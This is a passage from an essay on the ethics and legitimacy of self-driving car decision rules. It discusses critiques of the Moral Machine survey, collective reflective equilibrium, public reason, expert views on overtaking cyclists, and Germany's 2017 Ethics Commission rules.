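Harris also accuses Awad and colleagues of ignoring the law on killing innocent people, and gives two English cases. In 1884, two shipwrecked sailors faced murder charges for killing and eating their cabin boy, who was in a coma, even though they did it to save themselves and a third man. In 2000, the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, which would kill the weaker twin and save the stronger. The court accepted necessity as a defence but, as Harris notes, limited its judgment to that case. Harris concludes that a mature democracy needs a long and careful process to decide such matters, and that it is naive to settle in advance who may die because of a car's programming.

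### Rules and emergencies

Paulo and colleagues reply that the law can change. A democratic legislature may act on any preference that a majority holds, moral or not, as long as the new law respects constitutional rights. Calling a preference immoral merely because it conflicts with the law would also be circular, since someone could equally call the law immoral for conflicting with the preference.

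This shows that surveys need not stay within existing law, but it gives no reason to change the law. Harris could accept that a parliament might legislate on these deaths after a proper debate, but he objects that a website isn't a proper debate. Awad and colleagues hoped only that the Moral Machine would start such a debate and prompt governments to organise public consultations.

Another reply is that Harris's cases are emergencies, in which people had to act quickly, while the situations covered by a rule for self-driving cars can be considered in advance. This describes the sailors better than the twins, whose case went through the courts before anyone operated. The distinction is still important because a court can refuse to generalise from one terrible case, whereas engineers have to give the car a general rule before any crash, even if it is only "brake and stay in the lane".

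People who plan a car's decisions in advance also lack an excuse that someone in an emergency can have. Paulo and colleagues describe a classic example from German criminal law, in which two shipwrecked sailors reach a plank that can carry only one of them, and one pushes the other off. The survivor has acted illegally but goes unpunished, because self-sacrifice is too much to ask of people. A programmer writing rules for a car is not in that kind of danger. If the excuse depends on the danger to the person who acts, a rule that kills someone needs a better justification than the sailor had.

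On a conservative reading of German law, only the person whose own life is at stake may be excused for sacrificing someone else. Paulo and colleagues object that a car following this reading might let two people die when it could have saved one of them, just so that the law remained "blameless". They consider this unacceptable in something as common as road traffic, and suggest that a state's duty to protect life might even oblige it to have cars save whomever they can. The argument is strong when staying on course would kill everybody, as in the earlier example of the mother and child. It is much weaker when staying on course kills one person and swerving kills another who would otherwise have been safe, because then staying on course causes no more deaths than swerving.

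The difference between a rule and a single act is also a problem for the Moral Machine. *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) argues that it is a mistake to approach a social question by using trolley-style surveys to work out what one individual should do while driving, then making that the rule for every car. If a driver instinctively steered away from a child and hit a pensioner, most people would probably forgive the driver. If every car did the same, all pensioners would knowingly live with a slightly higher risk for other people's benefit. Someone could approve of the driver and object to the rule, but could not express both opinions by clicking on a picture of one accident.

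### Majorities and moral experts

Harris says majorities are not necessarily right. Paulo and colleagues agree, but reply that majorities are not usually wrong either, and that individual philosophers can also be wrong. This leaves open how much more weight a large majority's opinion should carry than one person's.

Whether a majority is likely to be right depends partly on how reliable each person is, as a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet shows. Suppose that 1,001 people independently judge a yes-or-no question, and that each has a 55 percent chance of being right. The majority will then be right about 99.9 percent of the time. If each person's chance is only 45 percent, the majority will be wrong just as often. Large numbers magnify individual reliability or bias, so the fact that the Moral Machine had millions of visitors does not show that their answers were right.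 The theorem also assumes independent judgements, and the visitors' judgements were not independent, because people in a society learn many of their moral views from the same sources.

Majorities have often held biased views. Savulescu and colleagues mention once widespread views about the subordinate role of women, the superiority of white people and the treatment of heretics, and think that people may one day see our preference for humans over animals as a similar prejudice. Visitors to the Moral Machine were not asked whether a car should spare members of their own ethnic group or religion, but smaller studies with trolley dilemmas have found that many people favour their compatriots, and that some discriminate by race or social class. A preference for one's own ethnic group should not influence policy, however strong it might be.

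The strength of a preference is a poor test of whether policymakers should adopt it, partly because the strongest preferences differ between regions. Awad and colleagues proposed the three strongest preferences overall, which include sparing the young, as building blocks for machine ethics. But in the Eastern cluster of countries, the preference for law-abiding people was stronger than the one for the young, and in the Southern cluster, the preference for people of high status was nearly as strong as the one for the young.

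The philosopher Peter Singer argues that because many moral intuitions have doubtful origins, we should forget our judgements about particular cases and rely on moral theory. Savulescu and colleagues object that there is no agreed theory. In the original trolley problem, utilitarians would divert the trolley, killing one person to save five. Some deontologists, who think that certain acts are wrong even when they do more good overall, would not divert it. A strict egalitarian should presumably toss a coin, to give each of the six people a 50 percent chance of survival. Policymakers would have to choose between these theories, and might choose the one that suits their own prejudices.

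The theories also rest on intuitions, those of a few philosophers whose background and experience may be quite unusual. Savulescu and colleagues worry that we would replace the tyranny of the majority, which John Stuart Mill warned against, with a "tyranny of the unusual few". Philosophers would be better judges if training had made their intuitions more reliable. But Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, whom Paulo and colleagues quote, found no evidence that any level of philosophical expertise reduces the influence of a question's order and framing on moral judgement.

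This is a good reply to anyone who would trust philosophers' first reactions over the public's, but a weaker one to Harris, who complained that the website's visitors were uninformed and had not thought about their answers. Philosophers may have ordinary intuitions and still know more about the arguments and their implications. If irrelevant wording influences philosophers and the public equally, that is a reason to distrust quick answers from both.

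Paulo and colleagues also mention moral relativism, the view that the truth of a moral judgement depends on the beliefs and practices of an individual or group. If relativism is true, public preferences might matter more directly. But even a relativist would need to ask whether thirteen clicks on a website express a society's settled beliefs. And if moral truth simply followed majority opinion, early opponents of slavery would have been wrong until most people in their society agreed with them.

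To guard against the tyranny of the majority, Paulo and colleagues would give the majority a decisive role except when it turns against an identifiable minority. Their example is a population in which 70 percent are elderly and vote that cars should save the elderly. The Moral Machine raises the opposite worry, because its visitors were disproportionately men in their twenties and thirties, and they favoured the young. Older visitors also favoured the young, so self-interest cannot be the whole explanation. Paulo and colleagues' exception is hard to apply, because almost any preference about whom to spare disadvantages some identifiable group, such as jaywalkers. Somebody therefore has to decide which preferences have good reasons behind them.

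### Collective reflective equilibrium in practice

Savulescu and colleagues propose a procedure for deciding this, called collective reflective equilibrium in practice (CREP). Unlike ordinary reflective equilibrium, CREP starts from the public's judgements instead of one person's. It also does not revise the moral theories, because its purpose is to find a defensible policy rather than the true theory.

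The first step is to collect the public's preferences, for example with a large online survey. The second is to screen them, or "launder" them, as Savulescu and colleagues put it. This means discarding answers that depend on the order of the questions, irrelevant wording or the respondent's mood, and checking that respondents understood the question, had time to think and reflect the whole population. Where possible, it also means comparing what people say with what they do. Savulescu and colleagues cite surveys in which fewer than 45 percent of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, although more than 90 percent of women who receive the diagnosis do.

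The third step tests the remaining preferences against several moral theories. These could be theories popular with the public, which would help the policy's legitimacy, or theories that philosophers take seriously after decades of criticism. Savulescu and colleagues lean towards the philosophers' theories, but want a balance. A preference gains support from each theory it fits, partly because more people can then accept the reasons for it, and partly because nobody knows which theory is correct. The test eliminates any preference that conflicts with most reasonable theories, however popular it is.

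This testing requires judgement, so the fourth step is deliberation. Where feasible, citizens' juries or assemblies discuss the issue first, and their conclusions go to a smaller group of policymakers, which may include ethicists, lawyers, scientists, lay people and members of marginalised groups. This group must find a policy that makes the best sense of the public's intuitions, without relying on its own. The fifth step is to submit the policy to the ordinary democratic process, which may still reject it. Savulescu and colleagues also want someone to audit what the cars do in practice.

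A referendum would be simpler than CREP. Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu's *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making* compares referendums with CREP on whether people's responsibility for their own health should affect their treatment. It finds that referendums often give coarse results that do not capture people's reasoning. Savulescu helped to devise CREP, so the comparison is not neutral, but the point is plausible. A vote to "spare children" would not show whether voters meant to include 17-year-olds, or whether they cared about children's innocence or their remaining years of life.

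### Four preferences put to the test

Savulescu and colleagues try the method on three preferences from the Moral Machine and one from a separate study, in which people always chose to save non-disabled over disabled people, even when the disability was mild. They use three theories. Their Kantian view treats everyone as equal in dignity and forbids sacrificing some people's rights for the good of others. Utilitarianism favours whatever produces the most well-being, and contractualism favours whatever people would choose behind the veil of ignorance.

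| Preference | Kantian view | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Rejects | Supports | Supports | Passes |
| Save women over men | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Fails |
| Save the young over the old | Rejects | Supports | Probably supports when the age gap is large | Open, perhaps only for large gaps |
| Save non-disabled over disabled people | Rejects | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Supports only for very severe disability | Open |

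The preference for sparing women fails CREP's test because a person's sex makes no clear difference to how much well-being lies ahead of them, and someone behind the veil of ignorance would want an equal chance of being spared whether they were a man or a woman. The same reasoning rules out preferences based on ethnicity or religion. CREP is most useful here because it gives policymakers a reason to ignore the preference for sparing women even though it is found all over the world.

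The preference for saving more people passes, with two theories and a large majority supporting it. On the strict Kantian view, which Savulescu and colleagues illustrate with the philosopher John Taurek, a rescuer who can reach either one person or five should toss a coin. But in a survey about intensive care, 107 of 109 participants chose to save five lives rather than one, and the other two preferred to toss a coin.

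Age is a harder case. In the same survey, participants chose between infants with different life expectancies. They favoured the infant who would live much longer, but mostly preferred a coin toss when the difference was as small as 40 years against 41. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that a car might likewise save a 10-year-old rather than an 80-year-old, but choose at random between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old. The survey is weak support for this, because the infants differed only in the years they had left, while people of different ages also differ in the years they have already lived.

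Whether a preference for saving non-disabled people is justified depends on facts as well as values. Savulescu and colleagues report considerable evidence that most people, including doctors, are bad at predicting how they would feel if they were disabled, and that disabled people are often highly satisfied with their lives. If the public's preference comes from this mistake, utilitarianism does not support it. Behind the veil of ignorance, a person might well toss a coin to choose between saving a blind pedestrian and a sighted one, but would not be indifferent between being permanently unconscious and being conscious.

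Savulescu and colleagues therefore leave open whether the exception should cover permanent unconsciousness, or even profound cognitive impairment. Self-driving cars may well encounter people with cognitive impairments crossing the road, but are unlikely to encounter unconscious patients there, so the exception would matter mainly for cognitive impairment, where it is most contentious.

### Who does the screening?

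Some screening is harmless. If a person gives opposite answers to the same case when it is worded differently, at least one answer must be wrong, and we can see this without a moral theory. But people often disagree about whether a preference is a prejudice. Savulescu and colleagues say that people who regard disability as a mere difference would see the public's preference as prejudice, and that it should then perhaps be removed before the comparison with theories begins. Others think that some disabilities really are disadvantages, and would keep the preference. Whoever does the screening could settle this disagreement before the deliberators hear about it. It would be safer to remove only confused or inconsistent answers at this stage and leave accusations of prejudice to the open deliberation.

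The way a question is asked raises a similar problem. Savulescu and colleagues judge the Moral Machine's results robust because visitors gave much the same answers whether or not they read the written descriptions, which rules out one kind of framing effect. Bigman and Gray found that answers changed much more when they added an option to treat people equally. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, says proper laundering includes adding such an option. But people are judging a policy when they have that option and a tie-break when they don't, so anyone who discards one set of answers has decided what the public was supposed to be judging.

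The Moral Machine's sample should also be a problem by CREP's own standard, which requires data that reflect the population and not "some arbitrary or privileged subset". If people who enjoy answering crash dilemmas think differently from those who don't, collecting more of their answers will not remove the error. The sample's enormous size is therefore not the reassurance that Savulescu and colleagues take it to be. They are also reassured that no demographic group reversed any of the nine preferences. That comparison is better evidence, but only about a fifth of visitors answered the demographic questions, and pensioners who seek out a website about machine ethics may not be typical pensioners. Hölzer notes that too few people from African countries took part for an African cluster to emerge.

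A self-selected sample can still show which preferences deserve a proper survey. Bigman and Gray's forced-choice results support the website's findings for Britain and the United States, but elsewhere those findings are closer to a hypothesis.

Correcting stated preferences by people's behaviour is the most doubtful part of the screening, because people do not always do what they think is right. The screeners would replace a moral judgement with a selfish one if they treated the cars that Bonnefon's respondents would rather buy as the respondents' true preference.

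### When the theories disagree

Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no "ready recipe" for cases in which some theories support a popular preference and others reject it. They suggest, among other things, giving more weight to theories that reflect the public's views. But the public's views are already the input, so this would count them twice. If most people favour the young, for example, theories that favour the young would gain weight for that reason and then appear to confirm that preference.

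The number of theories on each side is not a reliable guide either. Savulescu and colleagues mention evidence that choices behind the veil of ignorance often closely match utilitarian ones. Two theories that usually agree provide less independent support than the table suggests. The result also depends on which theories the deliberators include. Savulescu, in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, credits Harris with the "fair innings" argument, on which resources should help everyone reach a reasonable age, originally about 70. If the deliberators added it to the list, sparing a child over an 80-year-old would gain another supporter, although the argument says less about a child and a 40-year-old, who are both well short of 70. (Harris has also argued that everyone's claim to a longer life deserves equal treatment, so the critic of the Moral Machine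 has not turned out to be its ally.)

Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, adopt CREP and add a tie-breaker. According to Hölzer's review, they think that neither ethical theory nor majority lay opinion is enough to settle what is moral, and that the case for a policy is stronger the better it fits both. Philosophers can help by formulating principles, explaining their implications and criticising them, but the public must have a say. If public opinion and moral theory together give no clear answer, Paulo and Kirchmair turn to human rights, because these express a long-established international agreement on fundamental values.

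Paulo and Kirchmair use age as their example, since the surveys and the moral theories both give conflicting answers about it. They therefore turn to the right to equality, which in most jurisdictions includes a ban on age discrimination, and conclude that cars should ignore age. Savulescu and colleagues used much the same method but thought that large age differences might count.

Hölzer, a doctoral researcher who also works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, likes the proposal but doubts that human rights are an independent tie-breaker. If the ban on discrimination expresses the same idea as Kantian ethics, appealing to it counts one side of the tie twice. Human rights can also rule out a policy without showing which of the remaining policies is best, and countries that have signed the same treaties sometimes interpret them differently. Human rights do have a practical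 advantage over public opinion, the tie-breaker that Awad and colleagues suggested, because the public's answer on age depends so much on the question asked that it could break the tie in either direction.

Hölzer also challenges what Paulo and Kirchmair call perhaps their most important finding, that most people think it right to protect the larger group. Paulo and Kirchmair cite Bigman and Gray's second study, reporting that 81.6 percent of participants chose to save more lives and 17.9 percent chose equal treatment. Hölzer suspects from the supplementary material that they swapped the two figures, which would mean that most participants wanted cars to ignore the number of lives at stake. The figures are probably not swapped, because Bigman and Gray call the result for lawfulness the only substantial departure from their first study, in which 60 percent chose to save more lives. If 81.6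 percent had chosen equal treatment in the second study, that would have been a much larger departure.

In practice, a car may be unable to follow the resulting policy. Hölzer writes that current systems cannot reliably detect a person's age, gender or social status, and cannot always tell how many people are in front of them. A car that swerves to save the larger group may therefore have miscounted, and its predictions about other road users may be even less reliable, so Hölzer would make braking the default. Even a car with no rule about age could put children at greater risk, because they are smaller than adults and harder for sensors to detect.

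## What makes a car's decision legitimate to people who disagree with it?

Suppose a city decides that self-driving cars must ignore people's ages. Some residents will still believe that a car should spare a child before a pensioner, and they will have to share the road with cars that follow a rule they think is wrong. Better arguments may persuade some of them, but probably not all. In Justice Everywhere's interview *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*, Himmelreich compares this disagreement to the one about abortion. People hold different reasonable views on both, and Himmelreich thinks we have politics to deal with such disagreements.

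If Himmelreich is right, we need to ask both which rule is best and what entitles a city to impose a rule on people who reject it. The second question is about normative legitimacy. Whether those people will put up with the rule depends more on its perceived legitimacy.

### A political question

Himmelreich objects that trolley-style cases elicit one person's considered judgement when a whole society has to choose, a situation that, Himmelreich wrote in 2018, seems to call for "a kind of compromise to overcome disagreements over issues of value". This applies to ordinary driving as well as crashes. How one person approaches a crosswalk has little effect on a city, but an algorithm that controls thousands of cars has a large effect, so the way it drives becomes a matter of policy.

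Keeling (2020), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, agrees that a rule for the cars needs broad acceptance, but doubts that this makes the question any less a moral one. Nearly everyone accepts the laws against theft and murder, yet the case for them rests partly on moral arguments. Acceptance may also be necessary without being sufficient. If the rule were purely a matter of social choice, people's preferences would determine it as votes determine an election, even if the majority wanted cars to brake less readily for an ethnic minority.

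Himmelreich may not have meant anything so strong. Keeling suggests that Himmelreich's best reply is that the problem has an element of social choice, but is not essentially a social choice problem. That seems right, but then some moral limits must apply to the compromise, and people will disagree about those limits too.

Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, separate politics from morality more sharply. They hold that a moral question is about what I should do, given that other people's interests matter for their own sake, while a political question is about what we should do, given our shared ends and the means we have. Suppose an owner who is late for a meeting could pay to override some of the car's safety features. Whether the owner should pay is a moral question, but whether the law should allow such payments is a political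 one.

Lawmakers who take the political view treat citizens' moral opinions as facts about the country, like facts about its road network. They can use a survey to help choose the means to an end, but not to establish what is morally correct. For example, a community that wants its traffic policy to save lives might give pedestrians priority in most circumstances, because they are the weaker party. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues also think it would be more useful to ask citizens about the public good than about crashes, for instance at consensus conferences, where citizens can deliberate with experts.

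The trouble is that a community's ends may be bad. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues accept that a community might rank individual freedom far above safety, as they think some have done with guns, and that its legislators should then look for the best means to its ends. Suppose a city ranks drivers' convenience above pedestrians' lives. By this standard, a rule that serves drivers efficiently is good politics, and a pedestrian who objects has no political complaint. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues would agree that anyone may still condemn the city on moral grounds. But the fact that the rule serves the city's ends does little to show the pedestrian that the city was entitled to impose it.

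### Premises that everyone shares

In *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, Brändle and Schmidt (2021) look for a position between Himmelreich's and Keeling's. They start from John Rawls's idea of public reason, which requires rules affecting basic rights to rest on premises that all reasonable citizens share, whatever their religion or philosophy. Rules for self-driving cars affect basic rights because the cars can injure and kill people. A utilitarian therefore can't impose a rule on a Kantian just because it produces the most well-being. This is stricter than CREP, under which support from utilitarianism counted in a rule's favour.

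A car about to pass a cyclist illustrates the method. The first step is to find out what people already agree on, using surveys, philosophical work and existing law. They might agree that everyone has a right to get around, and that nobody has a right to impose a serious health risk on someone else. These commitments conflict here, so the second step is to adjust them until they fit together. Any commitment can be revised, and there will be several ways to make them fit. One system might let cars pass only with a wide margin, while another might forbid passing on narrow roads altogether. The last step is to choose the system that is most plausible as a whole, which Brändle and Schmidt call a full reflective equilibrium. It is "full" because it is built from commitments that all reasonable citizens share, whereas one person can reach an ordinary reflective equilibrium alone.

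The reasons for the margin must also be ones that people can share. Brändle and Schmidt mention two that might qualify. A cyclist is more easily hurt than someone inside a car, and the car's user brought a fast, heavy object onto the road, so it would be unfair to leave the cyclist with most of the danger.

Public reason makes a rule more stable than compromise does, because people who accept the reasons for a rule have less cause to overturn it. A compromise lasts only as long as the balance of power behind it. Minneapolis came within two council votes of requiring a human monitor in every robotaxi, and one election could change that result. Public reason also lets citizens see the rule as one they would have adopted themselves on reflection. This second advantage is the better answer to the resident who wanted cars to spare children, because it explains how someone can lose the argument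 about a rule without simply being overpowered.

It works only if people share enough premises, as Brändle and Schmidt recognise. Everyone might agree that safety matters and that nobody should be treated as an object, yet still disagree about whether a car may swerve away from five people and into one. In that case they suggest, as a stopgap, holding the cars to roughly the same rules as human drivers and leaving further decisions to majority vote. But traffic law is full of terms like "anticipatory driving" that are hard to turn into software. The stopgap would also waste an opportunity, because a machine could follow better rules than a human can. And it could fail if people could not agree on what makes a human driver good enough to serve as the standard.

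Brändle and Schmidt conclude that a society might then be justified in prohibiting the cars. But a ban needs a justification too, because lack of agreement about a new rule doesn't make the old arrangement legitimate by default. If self-driving cars would prevent many deaths, people left at risk from human drivers could reasonably ask which shared premise required the ban.

### People who never chose the risk

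A robotaxi's passengers choose to get in, and could take the bus if they disliked the company's rules, but the people it drives past have made no such choice. Brändle and Schmidt treat this as the main reason a liberal democracy has to regulate the cars, since their use exposes other people to risks of injury and death.

Legitimacy can't require each person's consent. If every pedestrian could refuse, there would be no cars on the road, with or without human drivers. Nobody individually consented to ordinary traffic either. Non-users can ask, at most, for rules made by someone who answers to them as well as to the passengers, and for a fair share of the benefits.

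Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues argue that giving priority to pedestrians doesn't favour one group over another, because all of us can walk one day and travel by car the next. This is roughly true across a whole country, but often false on a particular street, where some people can't afford robotaxis and others cycle everywhere. These people benefit mainly if the cars make the streets safer for them, which a lower total death toll doesn't guarantee. In Awad's invented example, one program saved 79 passengers but only one cyclist. The cyclists are no worse off than before, but they could still ask why nearly all the improvement went to the passengers.

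### What might persuade the losing side?

These arguments are about when a rule is legitimate, but people may respond to other things. A good test would describe a crash to participants and independently vary who got hurt and whether a company or a legislature wrote the car's rule. If participants who read about the same outcome responded differently depending on who wrote the rule, the procedure would matter to them in its own right. Polls can't show this, because people who want a regulator may want one only because they expect regulated cars to be safer.

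People do seem to want an authorised body to set the rules. *Self-driving but guided by people* (Reed, Houghton and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of more than 2,000 people and two workshops, run for a British project, about a self-driving city bus service. Of eight kinds of ethical value, safety, legality and trust featured most prominently, and cost had the lowest priority. Reed and colleagues suggest that trust is the most important of these, because people would come to trust a service that they knew to be safe and within rules set by a competent authority. Trust would then depend on both safety and authority, and a poll can't separate their effects. People may also disagree about which authority is competent. In San Diego, a state commission approved the robotaxis, but the city council thought that cities should decide.

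The evidence on public input is weaker still. The British project shows that people have opinions about a bus's behaviour and will give them when asked, but not that being consulted makes those who get their way less often more willing to accept the result. Saarinen's discussion group in Finland changed its answer about age after talking, but that doesn't show whether people who still disagree with a decision would accept it. Consultation could even make them less willing to accept it if they conclude that nobody listened.

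Equal treatment has better support, because De Freitas and Cikara's experiment on outrage comes close to the test described above. People were more outraged when a car deliberately discriminated than when it killed indiscriminately, even if discriminating spared a child, so they were objecting to how the car decided and not only to who died. Outrage probably goes along with believing the company had no right to write the rule, though the two aren't quite the same.

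What counts as equal treatment is less clear. Participants in the British project wanted all road users to have equal protection, but a car that leaves the same gap for a cyclist as for a truck protects the cyclist less.

Another possible source of legitimacy is an explanation that the injured person could accept. *According to Whose Morals?* (2025) holds that people need to know which principles a car will follow and be able to agree to them. It also points out that it is hard to say afterwards why a deep-learning system caused an accident. Even a complete technical explanation might not be enough. A cyclist injured by a car using a planner like Geisslinger's could learn that the chosen path had the lowest penalty score and still ask who decided how much a cyclist's risk should count. Franklin's finding that people make allowances for difficult situations suggests that an honest account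 of the circumstances might soften their judgement, but this evidence is indirect because the experiment varied the situation rather than the explanation.

People may also want to know who will answer for a decision. Philosophers who write about "meaningful human control" set two conditions for it. A machine should respond to the relevant human reasons, which they call tracking, and it should be possible to trace responsibility for what it does back to particular people, which they call tracing. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026), a doctoral dissertation, reports simulator experiments in which data on driving behaviour captured some aspects of tracking but could not reveal tracing. That makes sense, because the way a car brakes doesn't show who will take responsibility if it fails to stop.

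The Cruise case suggests that answerability matters to officials, but we can't tell from it how much. The accident was horrifying even apart from the company's concealment, and nobody knows how people would have judged it if Cruise had reported it fully at once.

Independent checking would make it harder for a company to choose what the public hears. It would also help show whether cars follow the rules society agreed on. Brändle and Schmidt warn that a system that learns from examples may not learn those rules, so even unanimous agreement about values wouldn't ensure that cars act on them. An outside tester could at least see what the cars do. But independent checkers can make mistakes, so their work needs checking too. The New York researchers who called Waymo's cars less safe than taxis were independent of the company, and Waymo found the flaws in their study. Someone who distrusts the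 company could easily take the retraction as further grounds for suspicion.

### Overtaking a cyclist

Most people will judge self-driving cars by how they behave in ordinary traffic, where the most law-abiding car may not look the most legitimate. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and 6 from industry, about what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. They sorted the answers into 13 categories of reasons, including safety, compliance with the law, fairness, efficiency, comfort and environmental responsibility.

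One category was social legitimacy, which here means that other road users see the car's behaviour as fair, courteous and appropriate. This is narrower than perceived legitimacy because it concerns how the car behaves more than anyone's right to make the rules. One expert thought a car should stop at a red light even when there is no danger, to show respect for shared norms. Others wanted cars to drive politely and not seem threatening, or pointed out that customs for giving way differ between countries.

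The experts then watched a video of a car on its way to work. Its passenger has an important meeting and will be on time if the car keeps up its speed for another 20 minutes. A cyclist ahead is travelling half as fast. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty at the moment, and no safe passing zone is in sight. If the car stayed behind the cyclist all the way, the rest of the trip would take 40 minutes.

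Only one expert, a specialist in the law on automated vehicles, said explicitly that the car should stay behind. Several others thought it should overtake, even though this would break the rule. They argued that a car crawling behind a bicycle would hold up traffic, frustrate its passenger and the drivers behind, and make the cyclist nervous. One said that not overtaking when the opposite lane was empty would look "stupid" to human drivers. In general, the experts were willing to compromise on obeying the law but not on safety.

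Suryana and colleagues had asked what would happen next, and some experts added what ought to happen, so this wasn't a vote of 17 to 1. The experts were also guessing at the cyclist's feelings, and a cyclist might well prefer a car that stays well back to one that squeezes past before the next bend. Still, the example shows how a car can obey the law and look wrong to nearly everybody present. Suryana's dissertation makes the broader claim that rigid or overly cautious driving undermines trust and public acceptance.

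Many legal systems excuse breaking the law when this is the lesser evil. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues apply this principle to a similar case, in which a small branch blocks the lane and a car that obeyed the double yellow line would come to a full stop. They argue that the car may cross the line to avoid a crash with the vehicles behind. California, for example, excuses such an act only if it prevents significant harm without creating a greater danger and there is no adequate legal alternative. That might excuse driving around the branch, but it would hardly excuse overtaking a cyclist to get to a meeting, since the car could legally stay behind the cyclist and nobody would get hurt.

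A simpler solution is to write the exception into the law. One of the experts said that British drivers may already overtake a cyclist who is going slower than 10 miles per hour. A car that uses such an exception does what people on the road expect, with the permission of a legislature that could also hear from cyclists.

### Writing expectations into the software

Reed and colleagues want to give the public's expectations a more direct role. People who learn to drive get explicit instructions and already know a good deal about how others behave, whereas self-driving software often learns from repeated exposure to traffic. To make up for this, their 2021 proposal would require the software to follow "ethical goal functions", mathematical descriptions of the behaviour society wants. The functions should have "democratic legitimacy", meaning that the communities affected by the cars have some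 input into them. Such a function might look like Geisslinger's formula, except that the public would help set the weights that engineers now choose.

The 2023 project identified several "red lines" with broad public support. Self-driving vehicles should improve road safety, operate within a clear legal framework, protect all road users equally, and not take risks to save time or money. They may share data with bodies such as insurers and the police, provided this is transparent and respects privacy law.

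These principles are sensible, but engineers would need to know how much risk is too much for how many minutes saved, and they can't get that from a red line. If no vehicle may ever take a risk to save time, the bus can't leave the depot, because it would always be safer parked. One of the experts in the cyclist study made the same point about insisting on zero risk.

The public's answers also conflicted. People in the workshops strongly suggested that the vehicles must always obey the rules of the road, while people who took the survey preferred a vehicle to break a rule if the alternative was a collision that injured someone. Reed and colleagues suspect that some differences arose because participants understood the scenarios differently, and propose showing people simulations and asking which behaviour they find acceptable. This might well help, but if people still disagree, someone will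 have to decide which answer goes into the function. Those whose answer is rejected will have had some input, but that doesn't explain why that person was entitled to decide.

Reed and colleagues also hope that their approach will help most people to welcome the technology, so that it is not "scuppered by a minority of vocal opponents". That is a reasonable aim for acceptance, but legitimacy also requires a justification for the opponents, who need one most. If the function only records what most people expect, it does not provide that justification.

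### When the expectation is a bad habit

Speeding is the clearest example of something people expect of cars but perhaps shouldn't. On many roads, a car that keeps to the limit often annoys the drivers behind it. One expert interviewed by Suryana and colleagues thought that cars should match the speed of surrounding traffic, even above the limit, when keeping to the limit would be more dangerous. The expert also thought that cars should obey the law at roundabouts, even where local drivers routinely ignore it. These views are compatible if cars should follow a common driving habit only when doing so makes the road safer.

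The argument for matching the speed of traffic has some force on a motorway, where there are no pedestrians and a slow car forces others to brake or change lanes. It is much weaker in a town. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that does 40 miles per hour in a 30 zone because everyone else does needs almost 80 percent more road to brake to a stop. Meeting the expectations of the drivers behind it may make the car popular with them, but it doesn't give the people crossing the street, who bear most of the risk, a reason to accept the danger.

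People don't always defend the behaviour they expect from drivers. Most drivers expect others to speed, and many do it themselves, but fewer would tell a child's parents that drivers are entitled to drive at 40 past the school. Public reason requires commitments that people can defend to each other, and a habit doesn't become one just because it is common. Courtesy at a junction probably can be defended in this way, since cyclists and pedestrians also benefit from it.

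The size of the fleet also matters. One driver who speeds along with the traffic hardly changes it, but a large fleet programmed to do the same would help set the pace for everyone, and a fleet that kept to the limit might slow other drivers down. A company that copies local habits is therefore also choosing which habits will last. If drivers are right that a limit is too low, they can ask the council to raise it, and the people who walk along that road can object.

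## How did Germany and the European Union decide what a car may do in an unavoidable crash?

Paulo and colleagues note that Germany took the lead in drafting a comprehensive law on self-driving cars. It began by consulting a committee of specialists, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which the transport minister appointed in 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a law professor and former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the 14-member commission. Its members included professors of law, philosophy and business ethics, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, a former federal prosecutor, the heads of the consumers' federation and the motoring club ADAC, and senior managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. No member came from an organisation of cyclists or pedestrians.

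The commission formed five working groups, one of them on unavoidable harm. It met five times in full session, tried out experimental cars, and heard outside experts in January 2017. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), appeared that June and contains 20 rules.

### The commission's rules

Germany's ethics commission said that cars should drive defensively enough to keep dilemmas from arising. If one does arise, the car must accept damage to animals or property to prevent injury to people. The commission saw a difficulty even with this rule, because damage to property can also hurt people, as when a road tanker spills oil or a big city's power grid collapses. It adopted the rule anyway, because cars could follow it and it would do the most good in most cases.

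For choices between people, Rule 9 strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features", and lists age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. A car that must hit either a child or an adult therefore may not favour the child for being younger. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, published under the heading "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies", an interviewer asked commission member Christoph Lütge about a similar choice between a child and an older person.

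Rule 9 is much less clear about numbers. It prohibits "offsetting" victims against one another, but adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The Ethics Commission reconciled the two by considering whether the victims can be identified when the decision is made. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court had ruled that the state may not shoot down a hijacked plane to save other people, because this would treat the innocent passengers as mere instruments. Those passengers are identifiable, whereas nobody knows who a car's victims will be when engineers write its software. Software that lowers every road user's risk equally is in everyone's interest beforehand, including those it later harms. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which is also in everyone's interest although it will harm a few people who cannot yet be identified.

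This resembles the veil of ignorance, and it depends heavily on the word "equally". Suppose, with invented numbers, that over many years 100 cars lose their brakes while heading for five pedestrians each, and each car could swerve into one cyclist instead. Under a rule that minimises deaths, 100 cyclists would die instead of 500 pedestrians. If everyone in town walks and cycles about equally often, everyone's risk falls by four fifths. But if the cyclists and the pedestrians are different people, the rule moves all the danger onto the cyclists, who had no reason to agree to it. The commission's justification therefore depends on who uses the roads and how.

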